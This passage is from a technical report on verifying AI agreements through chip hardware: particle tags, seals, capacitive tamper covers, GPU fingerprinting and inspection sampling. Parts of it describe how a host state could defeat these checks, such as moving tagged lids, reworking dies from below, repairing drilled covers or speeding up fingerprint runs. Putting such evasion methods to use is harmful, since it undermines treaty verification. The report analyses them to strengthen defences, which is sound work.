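Real crystals vary in size, and the large ones take up a disproportionate share of the volume, so allowing for the spread that Merkle and colleagues measured cuts the count to about 7,000. Flat flakes take up less room than spheres of the same width, which raises the count again. Ten thousand is a reasonable round figure, consistent with Tolk's statement that a forger would have to place thousands of reflectors.

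A millimetre may be too thick for a crowded circuit board. A layer 0.2 millimetres thick would hold about 2,600 of the same idealised crystals and would be barely deeper than one crystal. If the sizes follow a bell curve, about two in five crystals would be wider than the layer is deep, and those would have to lie fairly flat. A forger could see almost every crystal from above and would have just one layer of crystals to reproduce.

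The thin tag's appearance would still change with the direction of the light, because its crystals would be tilted at different angles. It would therefore be harder to copy than a printed picture, but it would lose much of the depth that Bauder's principles call for. Finer crystals would help. With particles of about 80 micrometres, as in the tags Smartt and colleagues describe, a 0.2-millimetre layer would be two or three particles deep and hold about 28,000 particles per square centimetre.

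A tag covering the whole top of a security chip five millimetres across would have an area of only a quarter of a square centimetre. At 0.2 millimetres thick, it would hold about 650 of the larger crystals or 7,000 of the smaller ones, with no room left for an alignment mark or identification number. Only a fraction of the crystals would glint under any one lamp. The chip would also fill only a ninth of the 15-millimetre-square field of view that Smartt and colleagues assumed for their tag readers. A reader with higher magnification could make better use of the space, but somebody would have to design it and measure its error rates.

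### Getting to the mark

The lid of an accelerator is flat, sturdy and large enough for a tag, but a heat sink or cold plate presses on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI hardware draws hundreds of watts. Most of the resulting heat has to leave through the top of the package.

A resin tag in that path would act as insulation. The temperature difference across a layer is

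ΔT = qt / k

where q is the heat passing through each unit of area, t is the thickness and k is the thermal conductivity. Assume that 400 watts pass through eight square centimetres, and that the mixture of resin and hematite conducts 0.5 watts per metre per degree. For a 0.2-millimetre layer, ΔT is then 200°C. The real figure depends on how far the lid spreads the heat, but no operator would accept even a tenth of it. The tag would have to go on the rim of the lid, the side of the package or the stiffening frame, where there is less room.

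A pattern in the surface of the lid itself, such as fine random scratches, would add no thickness and could stay under the heat sink. To read it, the inspector would have to ask the host to shut down the server, unscrew the heat sink and wipe off the thermal paste. Wiping could scratch the pattern, and the host would risk damage to an expensive processor.

The delay matters because inspectors may have to check many chips. If a host has swapped 10 per cent of its accelerators, a random sample of 44 gives a 99 per cent chance of including at least one swapped chip. If it has swapped one in a thousand, the same chance requires a sample of about 4,600. At an hour for each heat sink, checking that many would take one inspector more than two years. Sandia's handheld reader would suit a delicate board, but it still needs a clear view of the tag.

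A chip package has no opening for a loop seal to pass through. The loop could perhaps run through the holes for the heat sink's mounting screws and tie the heat sink to the board, with the package trapped between them. Lifting the heat sink would then require cutting the loop, but a host could still cut into the board from underneath.

A particle tag can also serve as a seal if it is placed across a joint. The useful joints on a chip package are between the lid and the substrate, and between the substrate and the board. A tag across both might show that somebody had changed the lid or taken the package off its board. But these parts expand by different amounts as they warm up, and a processor may go from idle to full load many times a day. The movement could crack the tag even if nobody has touched the package.

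### From the package to the die

If the tag survives all this and matches its reference reading, the inspector knows that the outer surface is the one she recorded. She still doesn't know whether the die inside, which does the calculations and holds the secret keys, is unchanged.

The easiest way to defeat a tag on an accelerator's lid is to move the lid. The host could soften the glue, lift off the tagged lid and put it on an undeclared processor. That processor would pass inspection while the declared one worked somewhere else. A tag across the joint between the lid and the package would prevent this if it reliably broke when the lid was removed. The host would then have to replace the die inside a genuine package. A large die has thousands of microscopic connections with resin packed between them, so replacing it is factory work, which some states are equipped to do.

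O'Gara and colleagues see weak points in the connections between an accelerator's processor dies, its memory and the interposer, a thin layer that wires them together. An attacker might separate these parts and reassemble them without altering any of them. They cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those workshops were adapting ordinary products for sale rather than trying to defeat a treaty, and reconfiguring a card is easier than taking apart the package on it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing, in which components compare identifiers and do not work in a new combination. Pairing could tie the dies to one another, which a mark on the lid can't do.

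The host may be able to alter a security chip without replacing anything. It could take the chip off its board, grind through the metal under the die, work on the silicon from behind, then fill the hole and solder the chip back in place. The tag on top would be genuine and undamaged, and the inspector couldn't put another one underneath because the contacts are there. The work requires skill, but the tools are becoming easier to get. O'Gara and colleagues report falling prices for scanning electron microscopes and for focused ion beams, which can add or remove material on a finished chip.

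A tag also doesn't help if someone altered the chip before the inspector tagged it. The manufacturer might have included a hidden circuit in the design, or the host might have changed the die before packaging. O'Gara and colleagues note that growing chip complexity makes it harder for attackers to find security features and for defenders to find hidden circuits.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and then check a few randomly selected finished chips against them. If 5 per cent of a large batch is altered, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including an altered chip. That could be enough for accelerators, because a host gains little from altering only a few. But if the host has altered one security chip in 10,000, the same sample has only a 0.6 per cent chance of including it.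 Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing at random which chips go into which machines, so that the host can't put the altered one where it needs a false report.

### Package, board, module or server

Inspectors could put the mark further out and protect more of the surroundings. The comparison below is largely inference because published tests cover only some of the parts.

| Place for the mark | What it would identify or close | How a host might get round it | Burden on the data centre |
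|---|---|---|---|
| Package | The outer surface of one chip | Move the lid, enter from below or replace the die | Reading may require removal of the heat sink |
| Circuit board | The board, and the package too if the tag crosses the joint | Solder a different chip onto the tagged board | Inspectors need to see the board |
| Module enclosure | One or a few chips, with their boards and connections | Cut through a wall or along a seam and repair it | Heat has to cross the wall, and repairs break the seal |
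| Server chassis | Everything in the server | Use air vents, cable openings or unsealed panels | Every repair opens the seal on many chips |

A tag on the package is closest to the chip but covers only part of it. A seal on the server blocks access to the underside of every chip inside, and inspectors can read it without dismantling anything. But the seal must protect a much larger surface, with openings for air or coolant, power and data.

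Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think chip-level protection may be more secure because an attacker has a smaller area to work on. They add that a larger enclosure may still be necessary to keep tools away from the chip's surface. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open whether each enclosure should hold one AI chip or several.

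Repairs are easier to account for when tags are on packages than when seals are on servers. Suppose 100,000 accelerators are installed in servers of eight, and 5 per cent of the accelerators fail each year. With tags on packages, inspectors have to record 5,000 replacements. If the servers are sealed instead, technicians have to open about 4,200 of the 12,500 servers, and inspectors lose continuity of knowledge for nearly 34,000 accelerators, most of which had not failed. Tags on the packages inside would let inspectors recover some of that knowledge, as long as the tags are readable while the server is open.

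O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small false-alarm rate per chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands. If each accelerator had its own enclosure and each enclosure gave one false alarm per century, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have nearly three false alarms a day. Putting eight accelerators in each enclosure would cut this to about one every three days, but each alarm would put all eight in doubt.

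### Covers that need no battery

Some module enclosures can detect tampering themselves. Makers of cryptographic hardware have long covered circuit boards with a mesh of fine conductors, and the hardware erases its keys if anyone cuts a conductor. A battery powers the monitoring when the main power is off.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes the drawbacks of battery-backed modules. The battery has to run from the day the module leaves the factory. Once it is flat, the keys are lost and nobody can tell whether the module is still intact. IBM specified one such module for use only between 10 and 35°C, and manufacturers typically ship these devices in insulated boxes with gel packs.

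Earlier designs without a battery left parts of the hardware unprotected. A random coating on a chip can produce a key that changes if someone damages the coating, but it leaves the circuit board exposed. A light-guiding layer over a board protects the top but not the edges or the underside. The Delft glitter device works on a similar principle, with a camera inside the resin.

The cover that Immler and colleagues built is a flexible circuit sheet for a board 14 centimetres across. It is about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Sixteen copper electrodes in one layer cross sixteen in another, which makes 256 areas where two electrodes overlap. Each area has a slightly different capacitance because etching leaves the copper tracks uneven. A circuit under the cover measures the difference between two neighbouring areas:

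γ = C₁ − C₂

Each area has a capacitance of about 45 picofarads. The two neighbours in a pair share most of that, along with most of the drift caused by temperature, so subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the random part, typically about 30 femtofarads, or less than a thousandth of the total. The 256 areas give 128 differences. The circuit sorts each difference into one of 40 bins and turns the list into a key, which decrypts the device's software. A hole puts some differences into the wrong bins, so the key is wrong and the software stays encrypted.

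The cover doesn't need to be monitored while the power is off, because any damage will still be there when the power comes back. At start-up, the circuit measures the cover in less than half a second. It keeps checking for damage while the device is running and can erase the device's secrets.

### Drilling through the cover

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers and drilled into several. They chose 0.3 millimetres as the smallest hole the design must detect, partly because industry standards and existing products use about the same limit. A hole of that size cuts at least one electrode in each layer. It upsets 16 differences along one electrode and eight along the other, with one in common:

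16 + 8 − 1 = 23

Each difference contributes at least 3.46 bits to the secret, and each bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. An unrepaired hole hides about 80 bits, even from someone who can read all the undamaged differences, but repairs reduced this figure.

| Attack | Differences changed, out of 128 | Bits left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | 80 |
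| 5 mm hole, electrodes rejoined with fine wire | 18 | 62 |
| 0.3 mm hole, electrodes repaired | 8 | 28 |

Twenty-eight bits means about 270 million possible guesses, which a computer can easily try. Immler and colleagues acknowledge that guessing was feasible for both repaired holes. A second check, of each area's full capacitance, would have exposed both repairs. But a host that could read the raw measurements from inside the device might work out the key elsewhere and never trigger that check.

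The researchers also made the five-millimetre attack easier than it would be in practice. Before fitting the cover, they had already opened the chip underneath, left out the heat sink and rejoined the inner electrodes. A real attacker would have to do that work through the hole. On the other hand, they lacked the tools to try patching one cover with a piece cut from another. They concentrated on the top cover, but the complete design also has a second cover underneath and barriers inside the edges of the board, because a host would look for the least protected side. An earlier version wrapped the whole board in an envelope, and *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) reports that the cover and the envelope respond to outside influences in the same way.

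Heat affected the covers less than it might affect a resin tag. The team tested three covers on one board between −20 and 60°C, and after correction the differences drifted by at most about a quarter of a bin's width. In an ageing test, the team repeatedly dried covers at 110°C and exposed them to damp air at 90°C. Most values returned very close to where they had started. The exceptions were in the bent flaps at the edges, which the team had not fixed in place as it would in a finished product.

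Like the glitter device, the cover has to tolerate ordinary noise, and that tolerance also helps an attacker who has damaged only part of it. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated how many measurements a secure design needs. They examined a scheme with 128 differences and eight bins, which its designers claimed gave 100 bits of security. Eight bins give three bits per difference, so destroying 23 differences hides only 69 bits. They showed that 100 bits would take at least 389 differences if the stored correction data are to reveal nothing about the key. For 128 bits, a common target for cryptographic keys, a design with eight bins would need at least 459 differences, while about 1,400 would be enough with four bins. A practical cover therefore needs a finer mesh or a larger area than the one Immler and colleagues tested.

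Such a cover would suit a security chip on a small board well, but an accelerator would be much harder to enclose. Immler and colleagues left room for a heat sink under the cover, but an accelerator's hundreds of watts of heat would still have to get out of the enclosure. One wall would probably have to be a metal cold plate, and the designer would have to protect the coolant openings and the joint between the plate and the mesh. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection deals with low-power devices such as smart cards, and they think adapting it to AI hardware may take substantial work.

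As with the glitter device, an inspector would have to rely on a signed message. The host could have built a substitute enclosure with its own key and registered it as genuine, so she would need a separate way to identify the enclosure. Immler and colleagues plan to surround finished units with resin and expect a visual check to reveal any change in its mixture of particles. If the resin contained reflective crystals, the inspector could compare their pattern with her own earlier pictures. The resin layer could be much thicker than a tag on a chip, as long as it stayed clear of the cold plate.

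## Tags and seals in proposals for AI agreements

Researchers who write about verifying AI agreements often want inspectors to identify chips and check them for tampering, but they rarely specify which device to use. There seems to be no published proposal to put a reflective particle tag or an IAEA seal on a chip. Researchers usually list seals as a general category, alongside cameras, guards and cryptographic keys.

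### Identified chips and sealed servers

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines an agreement under which every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier and governments report where each chip is. Inspectors choose identifiers at random from the list for a data centre, and the operator must show them those chips. They also count the chips in the server rooms and watch the exits, in case the host tries to move undeclared chips before the inspectors reach them. Each chip might have to stay at a site for a minimum period, so that the operator can't explain every missing chip by saying it has just left.

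Baker's inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for tampering, with video surveillance and human informants as further safeguards. Baker doesn't specify what they would look for on the chip. The identifier has to be hard to copy, because otherwise a host could put whatever number the inspectors ask for on any chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would also have inspectors use unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present. It suggests tamper-evident seals or packaging on the chips, along with video surveillance and perhaps signed reports from the chips, and estimates that this would take one to five years.

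Other researchers would protect the whole server. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. One compares declared computing with outside measurements such as power use. For that approach, the paper lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

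Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware should make tampering evident, as IAEA verification does, rather than try to keep every attacker out. This lower standard makes the device easier to build, but someone has to inspect it in person. O'Gara and colleagues think inspections and seals could help detect tampering, but they see a clear limit to how thorough such inspections could be.

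### Replica servers and returned chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a recent US indictment that illustrates the weakness of printed serial numbers. According to the charges, three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme replaced the real servers with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

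An inspector who read only the serial numbers could have accepted the replicas as genuine. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to examine the labels for tampering. They suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and a cryptographically signed reply from a powered-on chip as slower but stronger confirmation. A particle tag would be much harder to copy than a sticker, but a tag on a server's case would not show that the accelerators were still inside.

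Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, choose chips at random by serial number. The owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chips to a nearby US embassy or commercial office. The short deadline makes it likely that a returned chip was already in the country.

Returns could also make a tag on the package more practical. The operator would already have to take the accelerator out of its server, so an inspector could examine it on a bench with the heat sink off, or send it to a laboratory. But a rival state might be much less willing than an export customer to hand over processors that had run its most sensitive models.

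The burden of random returns depends on the size of the fleet. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor in most AI accelerators, in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. They conclude that random returns would add only a small fraction to the work of ordinary replacement. At the study's rate, a fleet of one million would need about 4,500 ordinary replacements a year, and 300 random returns would add about 7 per cent. A fleet of 10,000 would need about 45, so the same 300 returns would be nearly seven times the number of ordinary replacements.

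### A sealed device or a guarded building

Some designs depend on a sealed device beside the accelerator. In one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor and an AI chip share a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor can record or restrict what the AI chip does, and the enclosure may destroy the chip if somebody breaks in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a version that reports the location of existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install.

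A host might prefer this arrangement because it could run its data centre with few foreign visitors. But both sides would have to trust the processor and the enclosure, and each would worry that the other had built in a hidden weakness. The host would also have the sealed device to itself for years.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper by Cankaya, tries to avoid relying on seals alone. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that can be left unguarded and still reliably reveal tampering by a highly capable state. Under the proposal, cameras, sensors or guards therefore have to watch the equipment, and inspectors occasionally check any seals as one of several layers of defence.

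In Cankaya's design, devices called network taps copy the data passing between the AI servers and the outside world. They compute hashes of the data, which are short codes that change if the data change, and send only the hashes to the inspecting side. Later, the inspecting side chooses some hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. Each side has its own computer there, and both computers repeat the calculation the host declared. A result leaves the room only if their outputs match.

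The two sides have to trust only simple parts that they can take to a laboratory, such as glass splitters that send the same light down two fibres. They don't have to trust each other's chips. Cankaya argues that nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have failed with all but extremely simple chips.

In exchange, the host would allow monitoring of who enters the data centre, which devices they touch and whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds. Cankaya expects a government or company to accept the system only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet built the complete system, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for other experts to criticise.

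Seals would still be useful in Cankaya's design, and they would probably fit its parts better than they fit a chip package. A network tap can have a housing with a hole for a seal's wire, and its surface should stay much cooler than a processor's lid. A rack door or cable duct could take an ordinary loop seal. The design also needs enclosures to stop data leaking past the taps. Cankaya lists an unsolved problem here, which is how to design a tamper-evident enclosure that could be made quickly in factories and fitted to existing hardware.

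The consequences of a failed seal would also differ. If a host opened a network tap without leaving a trace, the cameras or the comparison between computers might still expose the tampering. If the host opened a FlexHEG enclosure and extracted the processor's key, it might be able to sign false reports indefinitely, unless the agreement provided for other checks.

| Proposal | Hardware level | Main evidence for inspectors | Role of tags or seals |
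|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | AI chip | Random checks of identified chips | Identifier required, but no particular device chosen |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | AI chip | Inspections, cameras and possibly signed reports | Tamper-evident seals or packaging |
| FlexHEG | Enclosure around an AI chip and a secure processor | Signed reports | The enclosure protects the key and the processor |
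| Baker and colleagues | Chip, server and data centre | Six separate approaches | Server enclosure needed for one approach |
| Cankaya | Network connections and building | Hashes, repeated calculations and physical monitoring | One layer among several |

### Fingerprints from a running processor

An inspector could also identify the die by how it behaves. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) worry that a host could extract the cryptographic key from a GPU, move the GPU elsewhere and leave a decoy to answer with the key. They propose recognising the GPU by small differences that arise in manufacturing.

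The program makes many parts of a GPU race to add one to a shared counter. Each part records the number it finds there, which shows the order in which the parts reached the counter. This order varies from one GPU to another, so it serves as a fingerprint. The inspector supplies a number called a seed, which determines which threads of the program take part and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so a host can't answer a new seed by replaying an old result.

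Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs, running each one ten times with each of two seeds, or 480 runs in all. They used eight runs from each set of ten as references and compared the other two with all the references for the same seed. The closest reference came from the correct GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, it was always correct. The lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the paired result is 98.5 per cent, which would mean 1,500 mistakes in 100,000 checks.

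The test was also easier than an inspector's task, because every GPU's fingerprint was already stored. If a host swapped in a different GPU, its fingerprint would not be stored, but one of the stored fingerprints would still be the closest match. Inspectors would therefore need a threshold for rejecting unknown GPUs, and 24 GPUs are too few to set one with confidence. Tee and Happel also leave for future work whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, and whether an attacker could simulate them.

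Using the fingerprint to check location from a distance is harder still. The inspecting side would time the reply, because a signal from farther away takes longer to arrive. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a host that made the program run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel about 2,900 kilometres and back. Tee and Happel recognise that a host might speed up the program or overclock the GPU to gain time.

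An inspector on site could avoid the timing problem by disconnecting the server from every other machine before running the test. A match would then be evidence about the silicon in that server, which a tag on the package can't provide. The test might not reveal a small alteration elsewhere on the die. It is also less suited to a security chip, which has no array of processors to race against each other.

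### How many chips to check

Suppose a host has swapped 1 per cent of a large fleet. If every check catches a swapped chip, the chance that n random checks all miss is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, inspectors need

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 298.1

or 299 checks. The number hardly depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. It depends heavily on the share of chips that the host has swapped and on how often a check catches one.

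| Share swapped | Checks needed if every check catches a swap | Checks needed if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59,914 |

The right-hand column assumes that misses happen independently. A host that has found a reliable way to move a tag could use it on every swapped chip, so all the checks would fail for the same reason. A larger sample would not help, so inspectors would do better to examine some chips by a different method.

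The sample also has to come from the whole fleet. If the fleet were split equally among 100 data centres and all the swapped chips were in one of them, inspectors visiting ten sites at random would have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting that one, however many chips they checked. Drawing 299 chips at random from the full list would cover about 95 sites. This is a strong argument for returns or remote checks, which don't require an inspector to travel to each site.

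Whether 1 per cent matters depends on the agreement. Baker assumes that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips for a year. In a fleet of one million, 10,000 chips are 1 per cent, so 299 good checks would be enough. For a fleet of 2.5 billion chips, which Baker also considers, a 90 per cent chance of detection would require 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. The upper figure is about twenty times the number of seals the IAEA verifies annually.

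### When a genuine chip fails

The best false-rejection rate in the package-surface tests with a moving lamp, which used only eight memory chips, was 0.0008. At that rate, inspectors who check 100,000 genuine chips should expect about 80 false alarms, compared with 0.1 at the treaty tag's target rate of one in a million.

A smaller inspection would produce false alarms less often. With 299 checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.0008 per check, an honest host would still have a 21 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. At a rate of one in a million, the chance would be about 0.03 per cent.

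Inspectors also have to consider how common cheating is. Suppose one chip in 10,000 is a substitute and the check catches every substitute. Among 100,000 chips there would be about ten real alarms and 80 false ones, so only one alarm in nine would be evidence of cheating. A host could plausibly blame any alarm on reader error, and would usually be right. At the lower error rate, nearly every alarm would be real.

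Cankaya describes the same difficulty for checks on computing. The threat of detection deters a host much less if the host knows it can dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting side treats every malfunction as deliberate. Cankaya wants engineers to test the system for typical false alarms before anyone relies on it, and wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

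For a tagged chip, the inspector could start the investigation by reading the tag again with different equipment. If the tag failed again, the inspector could test the processor's fingerprint or have the processor sign a message. A second test that wrongly rejects one genuine chip in a thousand would reduce the 80 false alarms to 0.08, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Another photograph of the same tag would not be an independent test, because crystals that had shifted in warm resin would spoil both pictures.

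The last step might be to open the package and compare the die with a known example. This would probably destroy an expensive processor, so the agreement would have to settle who pays if the chip turns out to be genuine. It would also have to settle who keeps the chip before the test, because the host could replace it and the inspecting side could tamper with it.

### One altered verification chip

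A single diverted accelerator would provide at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power in the smallest violation Baker considers, so inspectors can tolerate missing a few. But the value of a report-signing security chip to the host depends on how many accelerators it reports on.

If each security chip reports on 128 accelerators, a host would have to alter 79 security chips to conceal the use of 10,000 accelerators. In a fleet of one million accelerators, that would be about 1 per cent of the 7,813 security chips, so a random sample of about 300 would have a good chance of including at least one altered chip.

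If one security chip reported on a whole data centre of 10,000 accelerators, the fleet would have only 100 such chips, and the host would need to alter only one. A random sample of 30 would have a 30 per cent chance of including it, and inspectors would have to check 95 for a 95 per cent chance. Checking all 100 would take little more work. Even at a false-rejection rate of 0.0008, inspectors would then expect only 0.08 false alarms per round, and with so few chips they could spend more time on each one.

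Inspectors need to check that a chip has not been altered, as well as that it is the right one. A diverted accelerator leaves a gap or a substitute in the server, but an altered security chip may still be in place under an undamaged tag and respond correctly whenever an inspector tests it. A host that has extracted the chip's key can also put it in another device and pass off that device's location or activity as the original's.

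Designers can limit the damage from a compromised security chip by giving each chip its own key and making it responsible for fewer accelerators. They can also require agreement between independent devices. In Cankaya's system, a host that took over one of the inspecting side's devices would have to make it produce plausible false results, and might have to do the same to a third party's device at the same time.
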